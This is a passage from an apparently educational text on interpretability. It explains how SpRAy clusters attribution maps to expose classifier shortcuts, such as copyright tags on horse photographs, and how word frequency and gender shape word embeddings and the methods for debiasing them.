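The next step compares every pair of maps. Delzer and Bender describe a version with a Gaussian similarity:

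sᵢⱼ = exp(−|*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|² / 2σ²)

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are two attribution maps written as lists of numbers, and σ controls how quickly their similarity falls with distance. The program keeps the similarity only for near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. The original study used a simpler rule, setting the similarity to one if either map was among the other's nearest neighbours and to zero otherwise. Using distances instead made little difference in that study.

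The similarities form a network of links between maps. To find out how many groups it contains, SpRAy computes a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − S

S is the table of similarities, and D has the sum of each map's similarities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, called eigenvectors, without changing their direction. If the maps form three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so one looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

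For example, suppose there are four maps. Maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4, and the only other link is between maps 2 and 3.

| Similarity of maps 2 and 3 | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.10, 2, 2.10 |
| 1 | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 |

With a weak link of 0.1, the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. With a link of 1, the four maps form a chain and no single jump stands out.

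The eigenvectors show which group each map belongs to. In the example with the weak link, the second eigenvector gives the four maps the values 1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1, so the sign separates the groups. SpRAy uses each map's values in the first few eigenvectors as the map's new coordinates, called the spectral embedding. A clustering algorithm can then assign the maps to groups. For real data, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

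Finally, t-SNE plots the groups on a plane, and a person inspects the images and heatmaps in each one. For example, Delzer and Bender trained a network on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The zeros formed two clear groups on the plot, one that the network had recognised by colour and one that it had recognised by shape.

### Horses with a copyright tag

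The best-known shortcut found with attribution maps comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that doesn't use a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier describes the patterns of light and dark in many small patches, summarises them for the whole image and for seven sections of it, and computes a score from these summaries.

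The usual test gave no reason to suspect the older classifier on horses. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks horse photographs above the others, was 80.5 per cent, compared with 81.6 for the network. Its mean score over all 20 classes was much lower than the network's, at 60.0 per cent compared with 72.1.

The researchers first noticed the problem by looking at individual heatmaps. In the network's heatmaps, relevance was concentrated on the horse and rider, but in the Fisher vector classifier's it was concentrated in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

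SpRAy then recovered this finding from the attribution maps of all the horse photographs in the test set. It found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier:

- photographs in which the relevance lay on a horse and rider
- upright photographs with a copyright tag
- wide photographs with a copyright tag
- photographs with hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's attribution maps. In both cases the eigenvalues indicated a single group. The analysis arranged the photographs by colour and composition, which a small tag hardly affects. So the tag stood out only in the attribution maps of the classifier that relied on it. However, the comparison did not include that classifier's feature vectors, so an ordinary similarity map of them might also have revealed the tag.

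When they then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse that the Fisher vector classifier had classified correctly, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier predicted "horse". Across the test set, it also found a much larger share of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without, while the tag made little difference to the network.

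The hurdles show why such a comparison isn't enough on its own. Both classifiers did better on horses with hurdles, but according to the attribution maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles often showed the horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that the network recognised easily. But this explanation relies on the attribution maps, and removing the hurdles from the photographs would be a stronger test.

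Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier learned the tag. It handles each section of the image separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. It was also trained only on PASCAL VOC, which is small and not very varied, whereas the network had already been trained on many ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras.

### Blue borders around aeroplanes

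For the horse class, SpRAy confirmed a shortcut that people had already found. The aeroplane class is better evidence that SpRAy can discover shortcuts, because the researchers had missed this one when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes.

The network accepts only square images. To make a photograph square, the program copied its outermost pixels outwards, so a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight gets plain blue bands at the top and bottom. The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps between them, and the t-SNE plot showed a small separate group in which much of the relevance lay on the top and bottom borders.

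The photographs themselves also formed two groups, one of aeroplanes in the sky and the other of aeroplanes on the ground. The attribution maps highlighted the borders of the images, but someone who saw only the groups of photographs could reasonably have explained them as ordinary variety.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in other ways, by mirroring the edges, cropping the picture, or filling the bands with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. In photographs without aeroplanes, adding plain bands in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. It rose more in wide photographs, which get bands at the top and bottom, than in upright ones, which get them at the sides.

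The network therefore uses plain borders as evidence for an aeroplane. It probably doesn't need them, since most of its relevance for this class lies on the aeroplane itself. The tests measured changes in the score, so they don't show how often the borders would lead to a wrong answer.

### Ranking classes in a large dataset

A person can look at the eigenvalues for 20 classes, but hardly for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy to rank the classes automatically. For each class, their program divides the spectral embedding into groups in several ways, for example into two groups, then three, and so on. It then scores each division by how far apart the groups lie compared with how spread out they are internally, a method called Fisher discriminant analysis. The class gets the average of these scores:

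τ = sum of separability(*C*) over all divisions *C* / number of divisions

A high τ means that the class's attribution maps fall into clearly separate groups, so a person should look at that class first. Anders and colleagues also draw the t-SNE or UMAP plot from the spectral embedding instead of the original similarities, so the groups on the plot closely match the ones the clustering algorithm finds.

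They applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of faces and a collection of skin photographs. They argue that the alternatives don't scale. Reading heatmaps one by one takes too long, and methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a concept work only if someone already knows which concept to test.

Anders and colleagues also explain why this kind of shortcut is harder to find than a backdoor, which is a pattern that an attacker adds to training images along with a false label. Spectral Signature, a method for finding backdoors, takes the feature vectors of all images with the same label and looks for outliers along the direction in which the vectors vary most. This works because most of the altered images show objects from other classes. A horse photograph with a copyright tag still shows a horse, so it may not stand out from other horse photographs.

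But τ measures only how clearly a class divides into groups. Harmless variety among the images can also divide a class, and a shortcut that the classifier uses for every image may leave it undivided. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the water in almost all photographs of boats, and the boats themselves often counted against the class. The attribution maps for this class formed one main group with one or two loosely connected smaller ones. The shortcut was still easy to see in the heatmaps, so it's worth inspecting the main group as well as the small ones.

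### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three free programs for this kind of analysis. Zennit computes the attribution maps. CoRelAy runs the steps that follow, such as computing the spectral embedding and trying different numbers of groups. It stores the results of each step, so a user who changes one setting doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

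ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser, linking the original images, their attribution maps, the two-dimensional plot, the group labels and any additional scores. Users can switch between classes, grouping methods and plot types, and can bookmark findings and share them with colleagues. Anders and colleagues write that they could identify biased strategies in ImageNet networks only because they had these tools. They don't compare the tools with other software in a user study, but the largest independent test of SpRAy relied on ViRelAy.

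### How well SpRAy finds groups that are already known

In that test, Delzer and Bender (2026) examined whether SpRAy can replace labelling by hand. Many methods for repairing a classifier require labels showing which images contain the spurious cue, and in practice these labels are usually missing.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets. Four of these had 1,000 images each, half from each of two classes, with a strong link between the class and a spurious cue:

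- Squares: the network should judge the brightness of a small red square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the network should tell whether a celebrity is smiling, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond: the network should recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the network should recognise breast cancer in tissue, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

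In the symmetric version of each dataset, 98 per cent of one class had one value of the cue and 98 per cent of the other class had the opposite value, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and only the other had ten exceptions. The fifth dataset, Follicles, contains real images of ovarian follicles. The network should classify them by maturity, and the cue is their size.

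The table shows how well SpRAy found the ten exceptions. The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset | Class with ten exceptions | Images labelled as exceptions | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 9 | 9 |
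| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Smiling | No usable labels | – |
| Blond, both versions | Both, or blond only | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer | 11 | 9 |

SpRAy worked well only for the squares. On Follicles, the share of correct labels ranged from 63 per cent for small growing follicles to 97 per cent for large growing ones. Small groups were part of the difficulty, but SpRAy also worked poorly with groups of equal size. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images came from the two hospitals in equal numbers, and only 71 per cent of the labels were correct in one group and 65 per cent in the other.

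SpRAy may have failed on Blond partly because it groups images by what the network relied on, and the Blond networks relied on gender less than the others relied on their cues. Even in their worst group, they classified about 40 per cent of new images correctly. The asymmetric version of Smiling is clearer evidence against SpRAy. That network classified only 1 per cent of its worst group correctly, so it relied heavily on the watermark, yet SpRAy still produced no usable labels.

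The task was harder than the earlier, successful search for the copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. In Smiling, every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied, with ten exceptions in 500 images. Most of those exceptions were also training images. In many of the datasets, the network classified all of its training images correctly but failed on similar new ones, so it had probably memorised the exceptions. If so, the attribution maps for the exceptions may not show the strategy it applies to new images.

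In another respect, the results are probably too favourable. Delzer and Bender knew the cue in each dataset and tried many settings until the groups matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same labels.

### Drawing the groups by hand

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms on the spectral embedding, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They suspect that the algorithms can't handle groups of such different sizes. They got much better results by plotting the spectral embedding with t-SNE and UMAP and drawing around the groups by hand in ViRelAy. All the labels in the table come from this procedure, so SpRAy still required a person to identify the groups visually.

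UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. t-SNE often arranged the images smoothly from one value of the cue to the other, without a clear boundary. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several plots together.

Sometimes the groups followed a different property. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. SpRAy grouped these images together and failed to separate the two colour casts. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. These were failures for the purpose of the study, but all the images with a black bar belonged to the healthy class, which makes the bar an unplanned spurious cue that someone looking for unknown shortcuts would want to find. Delzer and Bender didn't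 test whether the network used either the bar or the background colour.

Readable heatmaps didn't reliably produce good groups either. On the celebrity photographs, heatmaps that made sense to a person often led to poor groups, while poor-looking heatmaps for the squares often led to good ones. The researchers conclude that good groups depend on heatmaps being similar within a group and different between groups.

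### Cues without a place of their own

Attribution maps work best for a cue that occupies its own part of the image, such as a tag in a corner. A heatmap shows where the relevance lies, but not which property the network used there. If a network classifies tissue by its colour cast, the relevance lies on the tissue, just as it would if the network recognised the cancer. If a network judges a follicle by its size, the relevance may lie on the outline, which also matters for judging how mature the follicle is. Müller and colleagues' heatmaps of celebrity portraits did not reveal gender as a cue for the same reason.

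A cue whose position varies between images causes a different problem, because SpRAy compares the maps cell by cell. Suppose one map has a relevance of 1 in a single cell at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere, and another has its 1 at the bottom right. The squared distance between them is 2, even if both cells contain the same copyright tag. It would also be 2 if the second map highlighted a hurdle in the middle instead. This is probably why the horses with a copyright tag formed two groups, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. A coarser grid helps only if the cue's position varies by a small distance.

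One remedy is to stop the backward calculation before it reaches the pixels. In the deeper layers of a convolutional network, each relevance score belongs to a channel as well as a position, and channels respond to particular patterns. If one channel responds to a pink colour cast and another to the shape of cells, their relevance can differ even when both respond to the same part of the image. Adding up or averaging each channel's relevance over all positions also removes the problem of cues that change position. People can't view the resulting list of numbers as a heatmap, but SpRAy can still use it to group images. Delzer and Bender computed relevance this way with an extension of LRP that can also trace relevance through selected channels only.

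The result depends on which layer one chooses. For the squares, a middle layer clearly separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, while the second-to-last layer split the largest group into pieces. For Follicles, Smiling and Camelyon17, the later layers usually worked best. The researchers found this by trying one layer after another and looking at the plots. Gender was not visible in any layer they tried, perhaps because it shows in many features, such as hairstyle, make-up, beard and chin shape, and ten exceptions are too few to form a consistent pattern.

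## Word embeddings: frequency, gender and other unintended structure

Attribution maps are computed from a class score, which word2vec doesn't produce. To explain why it places two words close together, we need to examine its training objective and the text it was trained on. Both allow words to be neighbours without being related in meaning.

### What negative sampling rewards

The skip-gram model learns to tell the true neighbours of a word from words drawn at random, a procedure called negative sampling. If "river" occurs near "boat" in the text, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

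log σ(*u*_river · *v*_boat) + sum of log σ(−*u*_x · *v*_boat) over *k* randomly drawn words *x*

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a large product for the true neighbour, and the second rewards small products for the random words. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 random words per true neighbour for small texts and 2 to 5 for large ones.

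Suppose the vectors could fit every pair of words separately. Over the whole text, "river" turns up next to "boat" some number of times as a true neighbour and some number of times as a random draw. The total is largest when the product of the two vectors equals the logarithm of the ratio between these numbers. For any input word *a* and neighbour *b*, this gives

*u*_b · *v*_a = log( p(b|a) / (*k* × q(b)) )

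where p(b|a) is the share of *a*'s neighbours that are *b*, and q(b) is the probability of drawing *b* at random. For example, let *k* be 5. If "river" makes up 1 in 200 of the neighbours of "boat" and 1 in 10,000 of the random draws, the product should be log 10, or about 2.3. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the neighbours and 1 per cent of the draws, the product should be zero.

Only p(b|a) depends on the word *a*. Two words therefore get similar vectors if the same words occur around them in the same proportions, whatever the reason. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water" and "weather", so their vectors are close together even though the words are opposites. If thousands of web pages in the training text end with the same footer, the words in that footer also occur near the same words, much as the horse photographs shared a copyright tag.

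The formula also assumes that the text is long enough to show what a word's neighbours usually are. If the model uses ten words on each side, a word that occurs 100 times has at most 2,000 neighbours, while the vocabulary may contain hundreds of thousands of words. So a rare word's neighbours in the training text are largely a matter of chance.

Mikolov and colleagues knew that frequency needed special treatment and made two adjustments. They draw the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power ¾, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. They also skip many occurrences of common words during training, with probability

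1 − √(*t* / *f*)

where *f* is the word's share of the text and *t* is usually about 0.00001. The program skips about 97 per cent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text. This made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of less frequent words.

Some rare phrases still had strange neighbours. With negative sampling, the phrase closest to "Alan Bean", an astronaut, was "Rebbeca Naomi", and the closest to "Ionian Sea" was "Ruegen", an island in the Baltic. Training with the vocabulary arranged in a binary tree, instead of drawing random words, gave "moonwalker" and "Ionian Islands" respectively.

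### The concept map of word2vec

Grossmann and colleagues also used concept splatters, their outlined regions on a similarity map, to display word2vec. They used vectors Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each of about three million words. As with ImageNet, the human categories came from WordNet. About 200,000 of the words appear in WordNet, but many of the sample words on the first map were very rare. The researchers therefore kept only the dictionary form of each word, which left about 55,000 words and 89,000 leaf entries in WordNet's tree.

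On the resulting map, nouns for abstract concepts lie apart from nouns for physical things. The nouns for physical things form smaller regions, including ones for plants, animals, medical terms, chemical compounds, food and drinks, and household items and places. This is expected from the training objective, since words on the same topic tend to have the same neighbouring words.

Overlaps are harder to interpret for words than for photographs. There are more WordNet entries than words because many words have several meanings. "Bass" is both a fish and a musical instrument, but word2vec gives it one vector, so its one position on the map counts towards both categories. Two categories may therefore overlap because English uses the same words for both, even if the model has learned nothing unintended.

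Grossmann and colleagues report no spurious strategy in word2vec, and none of the four participants in their study explored its word map. The map therefore shows that the tool can handle a large vocabulary, but not that people can use it to find unintended structure in one.

The tool would make one such structure, word frequency, particularly hard to see. WordNet has no category for rare words, so no region can have that title. The tool also shows each region's most common words as samples, so a region of mostly rare words would look more ordinary than it is. Colouring the points by frequency would avoid both problems, and other researchers have made such plots.

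### Rare words in a region of their own

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News and the word vectors of a translation program. They called the most frequent 20 per cent of each vocabulary popular and the rest rare. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions with a method closely related to PCA and coloured popular words blue and rare words red. In both models, the two groups occupied different regions of the plot. As with PCA, groups that are separate in the plot are also separate in the full space.

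The neighbours of rare words were often unrelated to them. For example, "Peking" had neighbours such as "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. More than 10,000 words were closer to "citizenship" than "citizen" was. Common words had sensible neighbours, such as "web" and "software" for "internet".

Gong and colleagues also report that more than 90 per cent of the neighbours of rare words were rare. But they define 80 per cent of all words as rare, so about 80 per cent of neighbours picked at random would be rare too. The separate regions and the unrelated neighbours are better evidence that word frequency shapes the embeddings.

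Their explanation is that training updates a word's vector each time the word appears, so a rare word's vector changes less. All vectors start at random positions near the origin, and those of popular words moved twice as far on average. A rare word's position therefore still depends partly on where it started.

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the directions along which word vectors vary most are related to word frequency. They studied several sets of vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, which fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur together. When they plotted words by their first two PCA coordinates, the relationship between position and frequency was visible. A PCA similarity map displays the same two coordinates, so a broad gradient across a map of a vocabulary may mainly reflect how common the words are.

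### Taking frequency out

Mu and Viswanath removed these directions to see whether the vectors would improve. They first subtracted the average of all the vectors, which was surprisingly large. In word2vec, its length was about a third of the length of a typical word vector. They then ran PCA and removed the leading directions *a*₁ to *a*_D from every vector:

new *v* = (*v* − *m*) − sum of (*a*ᵢ · *v*) *a*ᵢ over the first *D* directions

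Here *m* is the average vector. They suggest removing about one direction for every hundred entries in a vector. With 300-entry vectors, they removed three directions from word2vec and two from GloVe. This is the reverse of ordinary noise reduction, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the weakest.

Gong and colleagues instead changed the training. They added a second program, the discriminator, which looks at a word's vector and guesses whether the word is popular or rare. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the word vectors learn to do their own task and to make the discriminator guess badly:

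loss for the word vectors = task loss − 0.1 × discriminator's loss

If this works, popular and rare words become mixed in the latent space, and plots of the new vectors showed more mixing.

Both groups tested their vectors on lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is 100 times the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarities of the vectors.

| Vectors and method | RG65 (65 pairs) | WordSim-353 | Rare words |
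|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, leading directions removed | 76.1 → 78.3 | 68.3 → 69.1 | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| GloVe, leading directions removed | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.8 → 76.8 | 46.4 → 52.0 |
| Skip-gram, trained with discriminator | 75.6 → 78.8 | 66.7 → 69.4 | 52.7 → 58.1 |

The average gain over both sets of vectors was 1.7 points. GloVe's score on RG65 fell, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent across all seven of their lists. They can't attribute the gain to frequency alone, because removing a direction removes everything encoded in it. If frequency were the whole explanation, rare words would probably benefit most. They did with GloVe, but they hardly benefited with word2vec.

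The discriminator targets frequency more directly, and the gain was largest for rare words. It also helped programs that take word vectors as input. Accuracy at judging film reviews rose from 92.4 to 93.1 per cent. An English-to-German translation program's BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4. Two simpler changes, giving rare words more weight in training and keeping all vectors short, made the translations worse. So frequency information probably did reduce the original programs' performance. But the researchers retrained each program from the start, which changed more than the frequency information, so this test isolates the cause less well than cutting a tag out of a photograph.

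### Similarity in shuffled text

The embeddings of frequent words might be close together because these words have more in common with each other than rare words do, and not because of a fault in the model. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by randomly shuffling the words of the English Wikipedia. Each word keeps its frequency, but the words around it are no longer related to its meaning.

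In shuffled text, *b* makes up the same share of every word's neighbours, so the right-hand side of the negative sampling formula no longer depends on *a*. With unlimited text, every word could therefore have the same vector, and all pairs of words would be equally similar.

Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText (a relative of word2vec) on the shuffled text. They grouped the words by frequency and computed the average cosine similarity of 500 random word pairs for each combination of groups. With all three methods, pairs of frequent words (at least about 10,000 occurrences each) had high similarity, and other combinations had lower similarity. A PCA map of the skip-gram vectors separated words by frequency even more clearly than with the original text.

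The likely reason is the amount of text available for each word. A frequent word appears near millions of random words, which together closely match the overall mix of words, so all frequent words get nearly the same vector. A rare word appears near a small sample of words, which differs from one rare word to another. This fits the skip-gram model, where the vectors of rare words are more spread out. A rare word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space can still be mostly rare words, because rare words make up most of the vocabulary.

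The pattern appeared in all 78 combinations of settings that the researchers tried, and with straight-line distance as well as cosine similarity. These methods can therefore produce similarity between words that share no meaning. The result doesn't show how much of the similarity in ordinary text comes from frequency, because each word's real neighbours also affect similarity there.

### Frequency mistaken for gender

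Social scientists use word vectors to measure stereotypes in large collections of text. A common measure of gender association compares a word *x* with a list of female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and a list of male ones:

gender score of *x* = average cosine similarity to the female words − average cosine similarity to the male words

A positive score means that the word is closer to the female list. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, computed this score for 222,144 words, using vectors trained on Wikipedia. In both skip-gram and GloVe, frequent words tended to score as male. In GloVe, rare words also tended to score as female.

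They then repeated the measurement on five shuffled versions of Wikipedia, in which no word has any real association with gender. The average score still became more male as words became more frequent, and the effect was large above about 10,000 occurrences. The researchers suspect that the word lists cause this. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, so if frequent words end up near other frequent words, they will seem closer to "he" than to "she".

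For comparison, they used a score that needs no vectors:

log( P(x | near a female word) / P(x | near a male word) )

If "nurse" is twice as common near female words as near male ones, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. In the shuffled text, this score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male at all frequencies. But it is noisy for rare words, and because it counts only direct neighbours, it misses indirect associations through synonyms.

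*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* includes an experiment on unshuffled text. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed almost as common. The remaining sentences use "he" in the same way as the deleted ones, so a good measure of gender association should hardly change.

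In GloVe, the gender scores changed enough to reverse the order of words. When "he" was made rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, every word eventually got a female score. Skip-gram scores were more stable and changed clearly only for frequent words. Making "he" a thousand times rarer is an extreme change, but researchers also compare words such as "african" and "european", whose frequencies can differ widely between text collections. The scores for this pair, and for "rich" and "poor", shifted in much the same way.

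A gender score can therefore misrepresent the text it is supposed to describe. Someone inspecting a map of the embeddings needs to check how frequent the words are before interpreting a group of them as a stereotype.

### A direction for gender

Some gender associations in word vectors don't come from word frequency. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Caliskan and colleagues, which found male words closer to words for careers and female words closer to words for family. A program that uses such vectors to sort job applications might rank women lower for some jobs.

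Several methods try to remove these associations by first finding a direction in the latent space that stands for gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and used PCA to find the main direction of the differences. A simpler way is to average the female words and the male words separately and draw a line between the two averages:

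*g* = (*f* − *m*) / |*f* − *m*|

where *f* is the female average, *m* is the male average and *g* is the gender direction, with length one. Linear projection then removes each word's component along *g*:

new *x* = *x* − (*g* · *x*) *g*

Bolukbasi and colleagues included this step in a longer procedure called hard debiasing. The procedure leaves the words that define gender unchanged. It also projects a list of pairs, such as "brother" and "sister", and then moves the two words of each pair apart again along the gender direction, which keeps the information that a brother is male.

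### What projection leaves behind

Removing one direction doesn't necessarily remove the word groups associated with it. Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that words still group by their former gender association after debiasing. Rathore and colleagues likewise warn that hard debiasing may leave some bias in place.

For example, suppose each vector has three entries, and "she" is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.3). The gender direction then lies along the first entry. Suppose also that the second entry is high for words in texts about offices and hospitals, and the third is high for words in texts about industry and finance.

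| Word | Original vector | Gender score | After projection | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.06 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0 |
| Receptionist | (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) | 1.02 | (0, 0.7, 0.1) | 0 |
| Engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.06 | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0 |
| Banker | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.7) | −1.02 | (0, 0.1, 0.7) | 0 |

After projection, "she" and "he" have the same vector, so every gender score is zero. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, as do "engineer" and "banker", while no similarity between the two groups exceeds 0.28. A similarity map would still show the same two groups. A program that had learned to prefer one group could still prefer it without any information along the gender direction.

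Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repeating the projection. It starts with the words at the two extremes of the line from "he" to "she" and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It then removes the direction that the classifier used and repeats both steps on what is left until no linear classifier does better than chance. The published code runs 35 rounds.

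In the example, a second round of INLP would find that the second entry minus the third still separates the groups. Removing this direction turns all four vectors into (0, 0.4, 0.4), which erases the groups but also the difference between a nurse and an engineer. Vectors with 300 entries contain much more information, so losing one direction matters less, but the example shows why critics say INLP destroys useful information.

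The OSCaR method is designed to avoid this loss. It finds one direction for gender and another for occupations, then rotates the occupation direction until it is at right angles to the gender direction. Other words rotate by smaller amounts, and those close to the gender direction hardly move. "Grandpa" and "grandma" therefore keep their difference, while occupations as a whole are no longer associated with one gender. Rathore and colleagues write that OSCaR lowers the standard bias scores about as much as other methods do. Associations between individual words may remain.

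### Watching the vectors move in VERB

VERB is an open-source web tool that shows these methods as a series of animated steps. The user chooses a method, the words that define the direction and a small set of words to watch. For linear projection with a few occupations, the display goes through four views:

1. A PCA map shows the chosen words as they are.
2. The map turns until the gender direction runs from left to right. "Nurse" and "receptionist" now lie towards the female side, and "banker" and "engineer" towards the male side.
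3. The tool removes the gender component, and all the words slide onto a vertical line.
4. A new PCA map of the changed vectors shows the occupations without a clear arrangement by gender.

Unlike a t-SNE or UMAP map, the second view has a horizontal axis with a known meaning and exact positions along it, so the user can read off how far each word leans towards either side. For INLP, the tool shows a new view for every round, which lets the user see whether the remaining words can still be separated. For OSCaR, it shows only the plane in which the rotation takes place.

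The last view is a less reliable check on whether the method worked. It shows a handful of words out of 100,000, in the two directions along which those few words vary most. A group can disappear from it and still exist among the words the user didn't choose. VERB also lists a word's nearest neighbours in the full space before and after the change, which is a better way to look for remaining groups.

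Rathore and colleagues also used the tool to look for new kinds of bias. They defined a royalty direction with "king" and "queen" at one end and "man" and "woman" at the other. "Majestic", "fancy" and "important" fell on the royal side, and "plain", "obnoxious", "considerate" and "attentive" on the common side. After they removed this direction, the adjectives were still arranged by gender, with "important" and "obnoxious" on the male side.

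Seven adjectives is a small sample, and each would fall somewhere along any direction. The placement of "majestic" near "king" is plausible, but people can also find explanations for words that fall on one side by chance. Testing several hundred adjectives, or comparing the result with directions defined by random words of similar frequency, would show whether the pattern is stronger than chance.

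### Faults in the model or facts about the text

Whether a gender association counts as an error depends partly on what the vectors are used for. Garg and colleagues, cited by Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, studied historical texts and found that the gender scores of occupations followed the percentage of women working in them over time. A historian would use word vectors because of that correlation, and removing the gender direction would erase it.

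A word embedding may place "engineer" closer to "he" than to "she" because most engineers in the training text were men. That is no reason for a program that sorts job applications to rank a woman lower. The association may describe the text accurately and still be a spurious cue for that task, like the grass in photographs of cows.

The frequency experiments complicate both positions. If the gender score of "war" changes from male to female because "he" has become rarer, the score is a poor measure of how the text portrays war. Wikipedia uses "he" much more than "she", which is itself a fact about gender, as Valentini and colleagues point out, but one can measure that by counting the words. A historian who wants to use gender scores therefore has to show that the scores reflect the contexts of the words and not only their frequencies.

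### From word vectors to a program's answers

A program that takes word vectors as input may ignore the gender direction, or it may rely on other properties that correlate with gender, as in the example of the nurse and the engineer. Its answers therefore need to be tested separately from the vectors.

Rathore and colleagues describe a test for gender bias that uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The second sentence repeats the first but replaces an occupation with "man" or "woman". For example, "The doctor opened the door" might be followed by "The woman opened the door". The correct answer is always "neither", because a doctor may be a woman or a man. A program that answers "contradiction" has probably applied a stereotype. The full test has more than a million sentences, and a higher share of "neither"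 answers indicates less bias.

This is close to an intervention test because the versions with "man" and "woman" differ in only one word. The two need to be compared because a program might output "contradiction" whenever the subjects of the sentences differ. If it does so equally often for both words, its low score is not due to gender.

Many newer language models compute a separate vector for a word in each sentence, so "bass" gets different vectors in a recipe and in a concert review. Valentini and colleagues note that these contextual embeddings do better when the surrounding sentence matters, but that social scientists still often use one vector per word to study whole collections of text. The frequency results may not hold for contextual vectors. Gong and colleagues found separate regions for popular and rare words in a translation program that was a transformer, the design behind most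 of these newer models, but they found them in its input layer, which looks up one fixed vector per word or word fragment. Repeating the measurement of similarity by frequency range at each later layer would show whether the effect persists once the model has taken the rest of the sentence into account.

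## Why a visible group may not be what the model uses

A program that takes word vectors as input may ignore the gender groups in them, and an image classifier may ignore a visible group in its feature vectors. Classifiers also sometimes rely on a property that forms no visible group. Both mismatches would occur even if t-SNE or UMAP did not distort the map, because the map leaves out the output weights.

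### Two numbers per X-ray

Suppose a classifier represents each chest X-ray by two numbers and predicts "disease" whenever their weighted sum is positive. The second number is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. In case one, the first number is 5 for hospital A and −5 for hospital B, and the weights are 0 and 1. In case two, the first number is 0.2 if the X-ray carries a small marker and −0.2 if it doesn't, and the weights are 10 and 1. In each case, all four combinations of the two numbers are equally common.

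| Patient | Case one: vector | Score | Case two: vector | Score |
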